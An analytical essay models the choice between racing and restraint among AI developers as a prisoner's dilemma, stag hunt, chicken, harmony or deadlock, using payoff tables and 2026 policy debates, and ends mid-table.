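# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken as models of mutual restraint in AI development

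## Racing, holding back and the games that describe the choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Writers on artificial intelligence have used three of its simplest models, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, to describe how AI developers choose whether to hold back for safety when a rival may press on. Each model implies a different remedy, so it matters which one fits. If two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will not keep a promise to slow down unless somebody enforces it. If they are in a stag hunt, each will keep the promise as long as it expects the other to. In chicken, each hopes the other will hold back, and the danger is that neither does.

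Suppose two developers, A and B, are working on the same kind of powerful AI system. Both think that faster work raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both. Each can either restrain, which means holding development to a pace judged safe, or race, which means developing as fast as possible. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice.

A and B may be companies or states. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI lists both among the key actors. The difference matters mostly for enforcement. A government can punish a company that breaks an agreement, but states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because they have no authority above them, as Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Two companies in different countries are probably more like two states in this respect.

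Restraint can mean several things too. It may be a full stop, a slower pace of the kind the heads of several leading AI companies called for in 2026, or just more testing before each release. Developers give up much more under some of these than others, so two developers might gladly match each other's extra month of testing and still refuse to match a halt.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

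Each player has two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. A player's payoff is the value it puts on an outcome after counting everything it cares about, including the risk of disaster. So a developer that ranks racing alone above mutual restraint may have weighed the danger and still prefer to be ahead. A payoff also doesn't have to be selfish. A developer convinced that the world will be safer if it wins the race also puts a high value on racing alone.

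A developer's payoff is T (temptation) if it races alone, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both race and S (sucker) if it holds back alone. These are the standard names in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Suppose both developers rank T highest, followed by R, P and S. The following table scores the best outcome 4 and the worst 1, with developer A's payoff first in each cell.

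| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is the action that gives it the most, given what B does. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply in both cases. An action that is the best reply whatever the other player does is called dominant, and racing is dominant for both developers here.

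A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a developer that switched to restraint would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1. If both held back, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

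This is the prisoner's dilemma. A only needs to know its own payoffs, not B's, to decide. This makes diplomacy harder, because assurances that B will hold back would not stop A from racing, even if A trusted them completely.

Swapping the top two payoffs, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone 3, turns the game into a stag hunt. A still does better by racing if B races, but A's best reply to restraint is now restraint. Neither action is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Mutual restraint is now self-enforcing, meaning that no outside penalty is needed to maintain it, but A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

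### Questions that identify the game

Two questions largely identify the game a developer is playing. Would it restrain if it were sure its rival would restrain? Would it restrain if it were sure its rival would race? The first answer depends on how R compares with T, and the second on how S compares with P.

A developer is in a stag hunt if it would hold back when its rival holds back and race when its rival races. It is in chicken if it would race when its rival holds back but hold back when its rival races. If it would hold back whatever its rival does, the game is harmony. If it would race whatever its rival does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and deadlock if it prefers mutual racing.

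Developers can have two different motives for racing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, separates offensive from defensive incentives to defect, meaning to abandon cooperation. A developer that would race against a restrained rival has an offensive motive, because it wants what it can win by being ahead. One that would race only against a racing rival has a defensive motive, because it is afraid of being left behind. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have both motives, players in a stag hunt have only the defensive one, and players in chicken have only the offensive one. An observer cannot tell which motive two developers have just from seeing them race.

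These questions are enough only if we assume that a developer would rather its rival restrained, whatever the developer does itself. In symbols, R > S and T > P. This seems a fairly safe assumption for AI, because a restrained rival competes less hard and adds less to the risk. Four unequal payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders. Six of these satisfy the assumption, and the five games cover all six. Harmony covers two because its definition doesn't specify whether T or S is higher.

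| Game | Restrain if the rival will? | Restrain if the rival will not? | Payoff order | Equilibria | What restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | T > R > P > S | Both race | An enforcer |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both race | Reassurance |
| Chicken | No | Yes | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains (either way round) | A settlement of who yields |
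| Harmony | Yes | Yes | R highest, P lowest | Both restrain | Nothing |
| Deadlock | No | No | T > P > R > S | Both race | Changed preferences |

National defence is the textbook example of a good that needs an enforcer. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* each citizen's dominant action is to contribute nothing, and only a state that can levy taxes can fund it. An agreement between developers who face a prisoner's dilemma only once also needs an enforcer, because each developer does better by breaking it whatever the others do.

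In a stag hunt, information can be enough to secure cooperation, without a threat of punishment. Jervis argues that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of trouble. How much reassurance a developer needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, since a developer unsure of its rival has to weigh how much it would lose if its trust were misplaced.

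In chicken, mutual restraint is each developer's second choice, but it is not an equilibrium, because each would race if it knew that the other was holding back. In the stable outcomes, one developer races while the other holds back, and each wants to be the one that races. Settling who yields therefore secures restraint from only one side. If that is not settled, the developers may aim for different equilibria, or play a third in which each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Either way, as the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda warns, they can end up both racing, which both rank last.

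Harmony and deadlock get less attention from theorists because their outcomes follow directly from the payoffs. Oye thinks they deserve more. His example of harmony is a pure economic liberal, who favours open markets whatever other countries do and so needs no treaty to keep them open. (Oye's own test for harmony, that a player prefers S to T, is stricter than the one in the table.) If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred arms racing to arms control, they were in deadlock, and negotiators could not have found an arms control agreement that suited both. Oye cites a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts use the three famous games too readily, and should first suspect deadlock when they see conflict and harmony when they see cooperation.

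The warning also applies to AI. A developer that tests a model for longer before releasing it may prefer to do so anyway, in which case the delay is no evidence that it would hold back against its own interests. Two developers that race may simply prefer racing, even if they believe speed is dangerous, because they may think that getting the benefits sooner is worth the risk.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarises a review written with Seth Baum, uses a coarser division. It separates coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive situations such as races, where they diverge. This is a useful first distinction, but the stag hunt doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the players' interests align completely at the best outcome and yet they may still end up racing.

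The two developers may also be in different games, so the questions have to be asked about each one separately. Suppose that A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B those of a stag hunt. A will race whatever B does. If B knows A's payoffs and expects A to act on them, B will race as well, although B would have matched A's restraint and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma. One developer can also cause deadlock on its own, since on Oye's account no agreement can leave both sides better off if either prefers mutual defection.

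### Where the games come from

Historians usually credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, members of a group the Rand Corporation recruited after the Second World War to study military strategy scientifically. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to play the equilibrium of constant defection. The colleagues did not settle into it.

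The prison story came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess they get moderate sentences, and if both stay silent they get light ones. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, just as A and B each did better by racing. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though many accounts credit it to Tucker.

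The stag hunt is two centuries older. In his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a passing hare. According to Oye, Rousseau meant the story to show that people in an early state of society could cooperate. In 1959, the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz used it to illustrate how states in anarchy fail to realise their common interests. The game supports both readings because it has two equilibria, one in which all the hunters cooperate and one in which none do.

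Chicken became a model of conflict after the philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear arms race in 1957 to a teenage dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and other strategists took up the comparison, and Anatol Rapoport, another peace activist, added the payoff table in 1965. O'Neill (1990) tells this history in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* to correct a common belief that game theory shaped nuclear strategy in the 1940s and 1950s. With a couple of exceptions, substantial game models of international strategy appeared only after the main ideas of nuclear strategy were in place. If O'Neill is right, the early Cold War provides little evidence about whether reasoning from payoff tables produces good policy.

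Two works did much to bring these games into the study of arms races. In 1971 Glenn Snyder reviewed the uses of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken in international politics, and in 1978 Jervis added the stag hunt. Jervis translated the hunters' preferences into those of states. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then keeping its arms while others disarm, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed while others are armed. Although mutual disarmament is every state's first choice, they may not achieve it, because one state might suspect that another has misread the situation or doubts some third party. Voicing such a suspicion makes the others warier and so more likely to defect.

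Jervis also found a case in which officials had ranked outcomes in much this way. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, when Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum concluded in favour of building. It did not cover the outcome in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In the terms used here, its author compared P with S and left R out. He had good grounds for building if Russia was going to build, but he did not ask whether Britain would still want the railway if Russia could be held back, so he could not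 have known whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

The payoffs can also change while the players stay the same. Jervis argues that the game becomes chicken if mutual defection grows so costly that both sides rank it last. Each side then has a reason to yield if the other won't, but also a reason to convince the other that it will never yield.

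## What decides which game is being played

Which game AI developers are in depends on how three quantities compare: how much a developer gains from speed, how much danger one racer creates, and how much danger a second racer adds. People who agree about most of the facts of AI development can therefore still disagree about which game is being played.

### A one-shot model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a Rand report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain itself by keeping to a baseline pace or to race by accelerating and giving less priority to reducing risk.

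One of the two countries develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other can still adopt the technology later and receives a payoff of B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the one that holds back still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both payoffs fall by c, the expected harm from disaster, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

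Under mutual restraint, each country expects the average of the two prizes, m = (A + B)/2. A country that races alone comes first with probability 1 − x, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, which equals m + G − c. Here G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the gain from speed, the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. The restrained country's chance of coming first falls by the same amount, so it expects m − G − c. If both race, their efforts cancel out and each expects m − c.

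Against a restrained rival, then, racing pays if G is greater than c. Against a racing rival it always pays, because the country bears c either way and would lose G by holding back. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if G > c and a coordination game, here a stag hunt, if G < c. The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but Abraham and colleagues present both as live possibilities and argue that it depends on how the United States and China judge the risks and rewards. (They also analyse a repeated version, in which the returns countries earn before AGI arrives matter too.)

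G can be small even if the prize is huge. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, G is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If racing improved the odds less, so that x was 0.4, G would fall to 0.8. With x back at 0.25, if first place was worth 100 and second place 98, G would be only 0.5. Anyone arguing that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to show that the runner-up would miss out on much of AGI's value and that racing substantially affects who wins, as well as that AGI would be enormously valuable.

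### When a second racer adds danger

The model has a single cost c, so one racer is exactly as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change, and note that changing it would change the game. The extension below was worked out for this report, not taken from theirs.

Let c1 be the expected cost of disaster to each developer if one of them races, and c2 the cost if both do. The payoffs become:

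- T (racing alone) = m + G − c1
- R (mutual restraint) = m
- P (mutual racing) = m − c2
- S (restraining alone) = m − G − c1

If its rival is restrained, a developer does better by racing when T > R, which simplifies to G > c1. If its rival is already racing, it does better by racing when P > S, which simplifies to G > c2 − c1. In both cases the developer compares its gain from speed with the danger its own racing would add, which is c1 in the first case and c2 − c1 in the second.

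| | G > c1 | G < c1 |
|---|---|---|
| **G > c2 − c1** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| **G < c2 − c1** | Chicken | Harmony |

Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation sort games by the same two comparisons, but they often call chicken "snowdrift", as in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*.

### The same prize, four games

Each table uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so m is 6 and G is 2, and only the danger changes from table to table. Each cell lists the row developer's payoff first.

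Suppose the danger is modest, with c1 = 1 and c2 = 1.5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **One restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **One races** | 7, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Racing brings 7 instead of 6 against a restrainer, and 4.5 instead of 3 against a racer.

Now suppose a lone racer is much more dangerous, with c1 = 3, and a second racer adds 1, making c2 = 4.

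| Stag hunt | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **One restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **One races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a developer would lose by racing, because racing would gain it 2 from speed but add 3 in danger. If the rival is racing, holding back would give up the same 2 and reduce the danger by only 1, so the developer races too.

The game is chicken only if one developer racing alone is fairly safe but two racing at once are dangerous, as when c1 = 1 and c2 = 4.

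| Chicken | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **One restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **One races** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does better by racing if the other holds back (7 instead of 6), but better by holding back if the other races (3 instead of 2). Mutual racing is as dangerous here as in the stag hunt, since c2 is 4 in both, so evidence about how badly an all-out race would end doesn't show which of the two games is being played. The games differ in how much of that danger is already present when only one developer races.

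Finally, suppose the first racer creates a danger of 3 and the second adds another 3, so c1 = 3 and c2 = 6.

| Harmony | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **One restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **One races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now the best reply whether the rival races or shows restraint. Mutual racing is more dangerous here than in the other three cases, but that alone does not make the game harmony. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 6, the game would still be chicken, because a developer facing a restrained rival would gain 2 by adding a danger of 1.

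Mutual restraint is self-enforcing only if c1 is greater than G, whatever the value of c2. So a warning that an all-out race would be catastrophic may not keep both developers restrained, even if both believe it. Each would also have to believe that racing alone was too dangerous to be worth it.

The costs in these tables are also expected costs, so they depend on each developer's own estimate of the risk. Two developers who differ only in how likely they think disaster is can therefore face different games. If one developer puts c1 at 3 and c2 at 4, it has the payoffs of a stag hunt, while a rival that looks at the same evidence and puts them at 1 and 2 has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

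### How much danger the second racer adds

If G falls between c1 and c2 − c1, the game is chicken when the second racer adds more danger than the first creates, which requires c2 to be more than twice c1. If the second racer adds less, the game is a stag hunt.

Several models of AI competition rule this out through their assumptions about where disaster comes from. One is that a single racer is as dangerous as two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the leader fails to align its AGI (give it the goals its developers intended), the follower suffers the full disaster too, so waiting does nothing to make catastrophe less likely. The severity of the disaster therefore doesn't affect when a player deploys. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war makes each side more reluctant to strike first. In the terms used here, c1 equals c2, so racing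 is the best reply to racing whenever G is greater than zero, and neither chicken nor harmony can occur. Abraham and colleagues similarly dismiss the conditions for chicken and harmony as unrealistic for AGI in their appendix, but their model also has a single disaster cost.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the same assumption, because only the alignment of the winner's AI matters and the chance that it is aligned is the same whether one side builds or both do. As the chance of losing control rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The essay's author accepts in a comment that harmony would become possible over a range of high risks if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a disaster. This fits the inequalities above, because the added danger from the loser's AI raises c2 above c1.

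In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk depends on how far the more capable of two firms is ahead of a safety threshold. While the firms are level, one racing alone advances the frontier as fast as two would and creates the same risk. But a firm with a lead can lower the risk by pausing, even if its rival keeps going.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a somewhat different assumption, that the winner's level of caution decides the risk. It assigns a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winning state raced and none if it paused. One racer is then less dangerous than two, because the cautious side might win. If a lone racer wins three times in four, as in the numerical cases above, the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two. The first racer therefore adds about 11 percentage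 points of risk and the second about 4. Even if racing hardly improved the odds of winning, so that a lone racer won only about half the time, the second racer would add no more risk than the first.

The danger could also come from each developer separately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies this way. Each company's most advanced system adds its own hazard, and a catastrophe from any of them wipes out what all of them stand to gain. This game is closer to chicken but still isn't chicken. Suppose two companies racing together face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan's illustrative figure for companies at full speed. If their hazards are equal and independent, each alone would carry a 50 percent chance, because the chance that both avoid catastrophe is half of one half, or 25 percent. The second racer raises the total from 50 to 75 percent,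 which is half as much as the first adds. With smaller risks, the two contributions are almost equal. If each company alone carries a 1 percent chance, together they carry 1.99 percent. G would then have to fall in a very narrow range to produce a stag hunt, so in practice the game would be either a prisoner's dilemma or harmony.

So the game is chicken only if two racers together create a danger that neither would create alone. Conflict between great powers, which Abraham and colleagues include in c, might be one such danger, if a contest between two racing states is more likely to lead to war than one state pulling ahead of a restrained rival. Two racers might also push each other to cut safety work further than either would alone. The extent of such dangers is an empirical question, and a model with a single disaster cost cannot represent them.

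### Why deadlock needs a benefit from speed

None of the values of c1 and c2 above can produce deadlock, in which both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. In this model R is m and P is m − c2, so mutual restraint is better whenever a race carries any danger. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives whatever the countries do and is worth the same after a slow race as after a fast one. When both race, neither improves its odds, so both take on the danger without gaining anything.

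Deadlock becomes possible if developers also gain from speed, for example because new medicines or profits arrive sooner. Suppose mutual racing brings each developer an extra benefit b, so that P = m + b − c2. Both then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint if b is greater than c2. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where c2 was 1.5, a benefit of 2 would raise P from 4.5 to 6.5, which is more than the 6 they each get from mutual restraint, and racing would still be dominant.

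Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a benefit of this kind. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but its own capability matters more, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Two firms that start level at the safety threshold are better off racing together than keeping pace with safety if the effective hazard is lower than the extra profit growth they get from racing. The effective hazard measures the risk of disaster they run along the way.

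The benefit can also come from how a model defines restraint. In the LessWrong essay, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody gets the prize. When the risk is low, this leads to deadlock if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. For example, if winning was worth 10 and losing −4, two evenly matched racers would each expect 3 before counting the danger, compared with 0 if neither built superintelligence. Developers who would be in deadlock over a permanent halt might therefore be in a different game if the choice was whether to slow down, which gives up less of the benefit.

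Which game is being played also depends on the period over which the players count their payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player gets 2.4 per round for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Before counting the risk, a single round is a deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. If the risk is higher than about 13 percent, both would do better if both were safe, even though being unsafe still gives a higher payoff in every round.

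## The case that developers face a prisoner's dilemma

The heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Martin (2026) said the companies seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That could equally describe a stag hunt, in which assurance would be enough for both to slow down.

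To show that two developers really are in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to establish four things:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Speed raises a developer's chance of being first, and being first is worth much more than being second.
3. The racer bears so little of the expected disaster that racing pays whatever the rival does (T > R and P > S).
4. Both developers still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P).

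Together these give the order T > R > P > S, so neither developer can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless breaking it carries a penalty. In the terms of the previous section, the third of these means that G, the gain from speed, is greater than both c1 and c2 − c1.

### Safety work costs speed

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the argument as it applies to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A responsible company has to curate its data, test its systems, study their likely effects on society, delay releases that may be unsafe and sometimes abandon a project. It could have spent the same money and time building a less constrained system sooner. Safety work may well speed up development somewhat, but the argument only requires that it does so less than other uses of that money and time would.

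A company might recover what it loses through restraint if customers preferred safer products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He still wants that race, but he has concluded that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly as well as invest in safety. A company that slows down gives up speed by definition, so this part of the case is hard to dispute if restraint means a slower pace. It is weaker if restraint only means more testing, which customers may reward.

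### Being first is worth much more than being second

A company that is first to market can keep its methods secret or patent them, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. Askell and colleagues add that if AI progress comes in sudden jumps, one company could get years ahead. They imagine a company today with tools for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Even if the race has no end point, companies that are close together have reason to hurry just to stay in front.

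But later entrants have advantages too, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules by the time they enter. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some research finds these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and they say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

For states, the argument is that stopping hands the lead to a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and influential version in 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote him and reconstruct the argument as claiming that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it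 while others do not can dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who reaches it, and that at least one rival is racing or is likely to.

Politicians and executives were still making this argument in 2026. President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Amodei wants a slower pace, but warns that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

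Fear of handing over the lead supports only half of the prisoner's dilemma. It is a defensive motive, in Jervis's terms, so it explains why a state would race against a racing rival (P > S) but not against a restrained one (T > R). To race against a restrained rival, a state must want to be ahead for its own sake or doubt that the rival would stay restrained. Trump's slogan comes closer to the first of these motives than Aschenbrenner's warning does.

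Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on T, the payoff for racing alone. They first write the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because they think a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

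Their more important revision lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest. A rival with only slightly weaker AI might still be able to resist, and one further behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint, so a state would lose nothing by racing against a restrained rival and would gain 1 by racing against a racing one. Racing would stop being the cautious choice only if T fell below R. It might, since the two philosophers note that their numbers leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory.

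### The racer bears too little of the danger

Companies usually have three reasons to make their products safe: customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can fine them. Askell and colleagues argue that all three are weaker in AI than in other industries, and that AI companies therefore don't pay for much of the harm they cause to others. Economists call such harm a negative externality.

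Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and most cannot inspect a complex AI model any more than they can inspect the software in an airliner. They could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures may be catastrophic or irreversible. Many of the victims will also not be customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. Harm from AI may be spread even more widely. Future generations cannot sue over it, and it is hard to hold one company liable if people gradually lose trust in what they read online.

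Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. If racing would gain it $100 billion, it is better off racing, even though the expected damage to everyone else is about five times the gain.

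Regulation could correct this, but little of it was aimed at AI when Askell and colleagues were writing. They thought that good rules would be hard to design and that companies might move abroad to avoid them. Drug companies also have a lot to gain from being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, AI companies bear only a small share of the danger because of current institutions, and governments could increase that share.

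The externality argument is strongest for disasters that a company's leaders would survive. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the company's owners and staff too, so they have reason to prevent that even without a liability rule. Askell and colleagues accept in a footnote that a harm large enough to hit the company and its customers isn't an externality, but they add that the company may still give it too little weight.

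Whether sharing the danger deters a developer from racing depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. In the previous section's examples, mutual restraint is worth 6, and racing alone would be worth 8 if it carried no danger. If disaster has probability p and would leave the racer with 0, racing alone is worth 8 × (1 − p), which is more than 6 whenever p is below 25 percent. If the racer considers extinction much worse than ending up with nothing, and scores it at −24, racing alone is still worth more than restraint when p is below 6.25 percent. So a developer can fear extinction and still race if it thinks the chance is small enough.

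Some decision-makers do seem to think the risks are exaggerated. When Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). Others may accept a high risk because they think losing to a rival would be nearly as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". This reasoning is a better explanation for racing when a rival is also racing than when the rival is holding back.

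A developer may also believe that the danger is smaller if it wins. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave "room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of the lead to make its AI safe. If he is right, the United States adds less danger by racing than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes that China would not start a preventive war and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety.

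*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and argues that no rational actor would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. The author compares the greatest regret each choice could lead to. A state that pauses while its rival secretly carries on could lose an enormous prize and end up permanently subordinate, whereas a state caught carrying on faces only a limited penalty, such as sanctions. The author concludes that carrying on is the safer choice.

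A commenter objects that the AI itself might win, in which case the state that broke the pause loses too and had no reason to break it. The author replies that this possibility turns the prize into a lottery, but that nobody could verify a pause anyway. This reply doesn't rescue the original comparison, because once carrying on could lead to extinction, the most a state could regret is no longer a limited penalty. Even without extinction, the comparison would not make racing dominant in the sense used here, because it considers only the worst case for each action.

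### Do both prefer mutual restraint?

There is some evidence that the leading AI companies would prefer mutual restraint to a race. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, even if it meant slower growth. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, supports slowing down now because he believes that, with today's models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

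Executives who call for caution may not mean it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also behave this way, since it prefers mutual restraint and still won't hold back alone. A better test is whether a company supports rules that bind everyone, including itself, because a company that preferred mutual racing would oppose them. Amodei later proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This is better evidence that he prefers mutual restraint than a general call for caution, though companies sometimes support rules because they expect their rivals to suffer more.

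Some people would rather everyone kept developing AI. One of their reasons is that more people will die if life-saving AI arrives later. Amodei takes this reason seriously, though he doesn't draw the same conclusion. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population. If AGI could prevent all of these deaths, and only people alive today counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes a great deal about what AGI could do, and giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay. But someone who thinks an extra year would barely reduce the risk could reasonably want to go ahead.

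Slowing AI development might not reduce its dangers much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slower development would also slow safety research. They reply that a race leaves less time to work with the models at each level of capability, and that many of the dangers need political and social solutions, which faster AI progress cannot speed up much.

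Developers might also prefer to carry on because a pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI with human cloning and editing inherited genes, where it is unclear whether the bans will ever be lifted. Its author sees a considerable chance that a pause on AI would become an indefinite ban, but is unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad. This objection applies more to a halt than to a slowdown.

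Others object to the powers governments would need. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a discussion thread started by a campaigner for pausing AI, one commenter puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5 percent and thinks most of the regulation governments are likely to pass would do more harm than good. The commenter is particularly worried that heavy regulation could make permanent totalitarianism more likely while hardly reducing the danger from misalignment.

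If two developers hold views like these, they are in deadlock and neither wants an enforcer. This is a problem for the prisoner's dilemma argument because the less danger a developer sees, the less likely it is to prefer mutual restraint. The table varies only the danger, keeping G at 2 and assuming that mutual racing brings an extra benefit of 1 because the benefits of AI arrive sooner.

| Danger | T | R | P | S | Game |
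|---|---|---|---|---|---|
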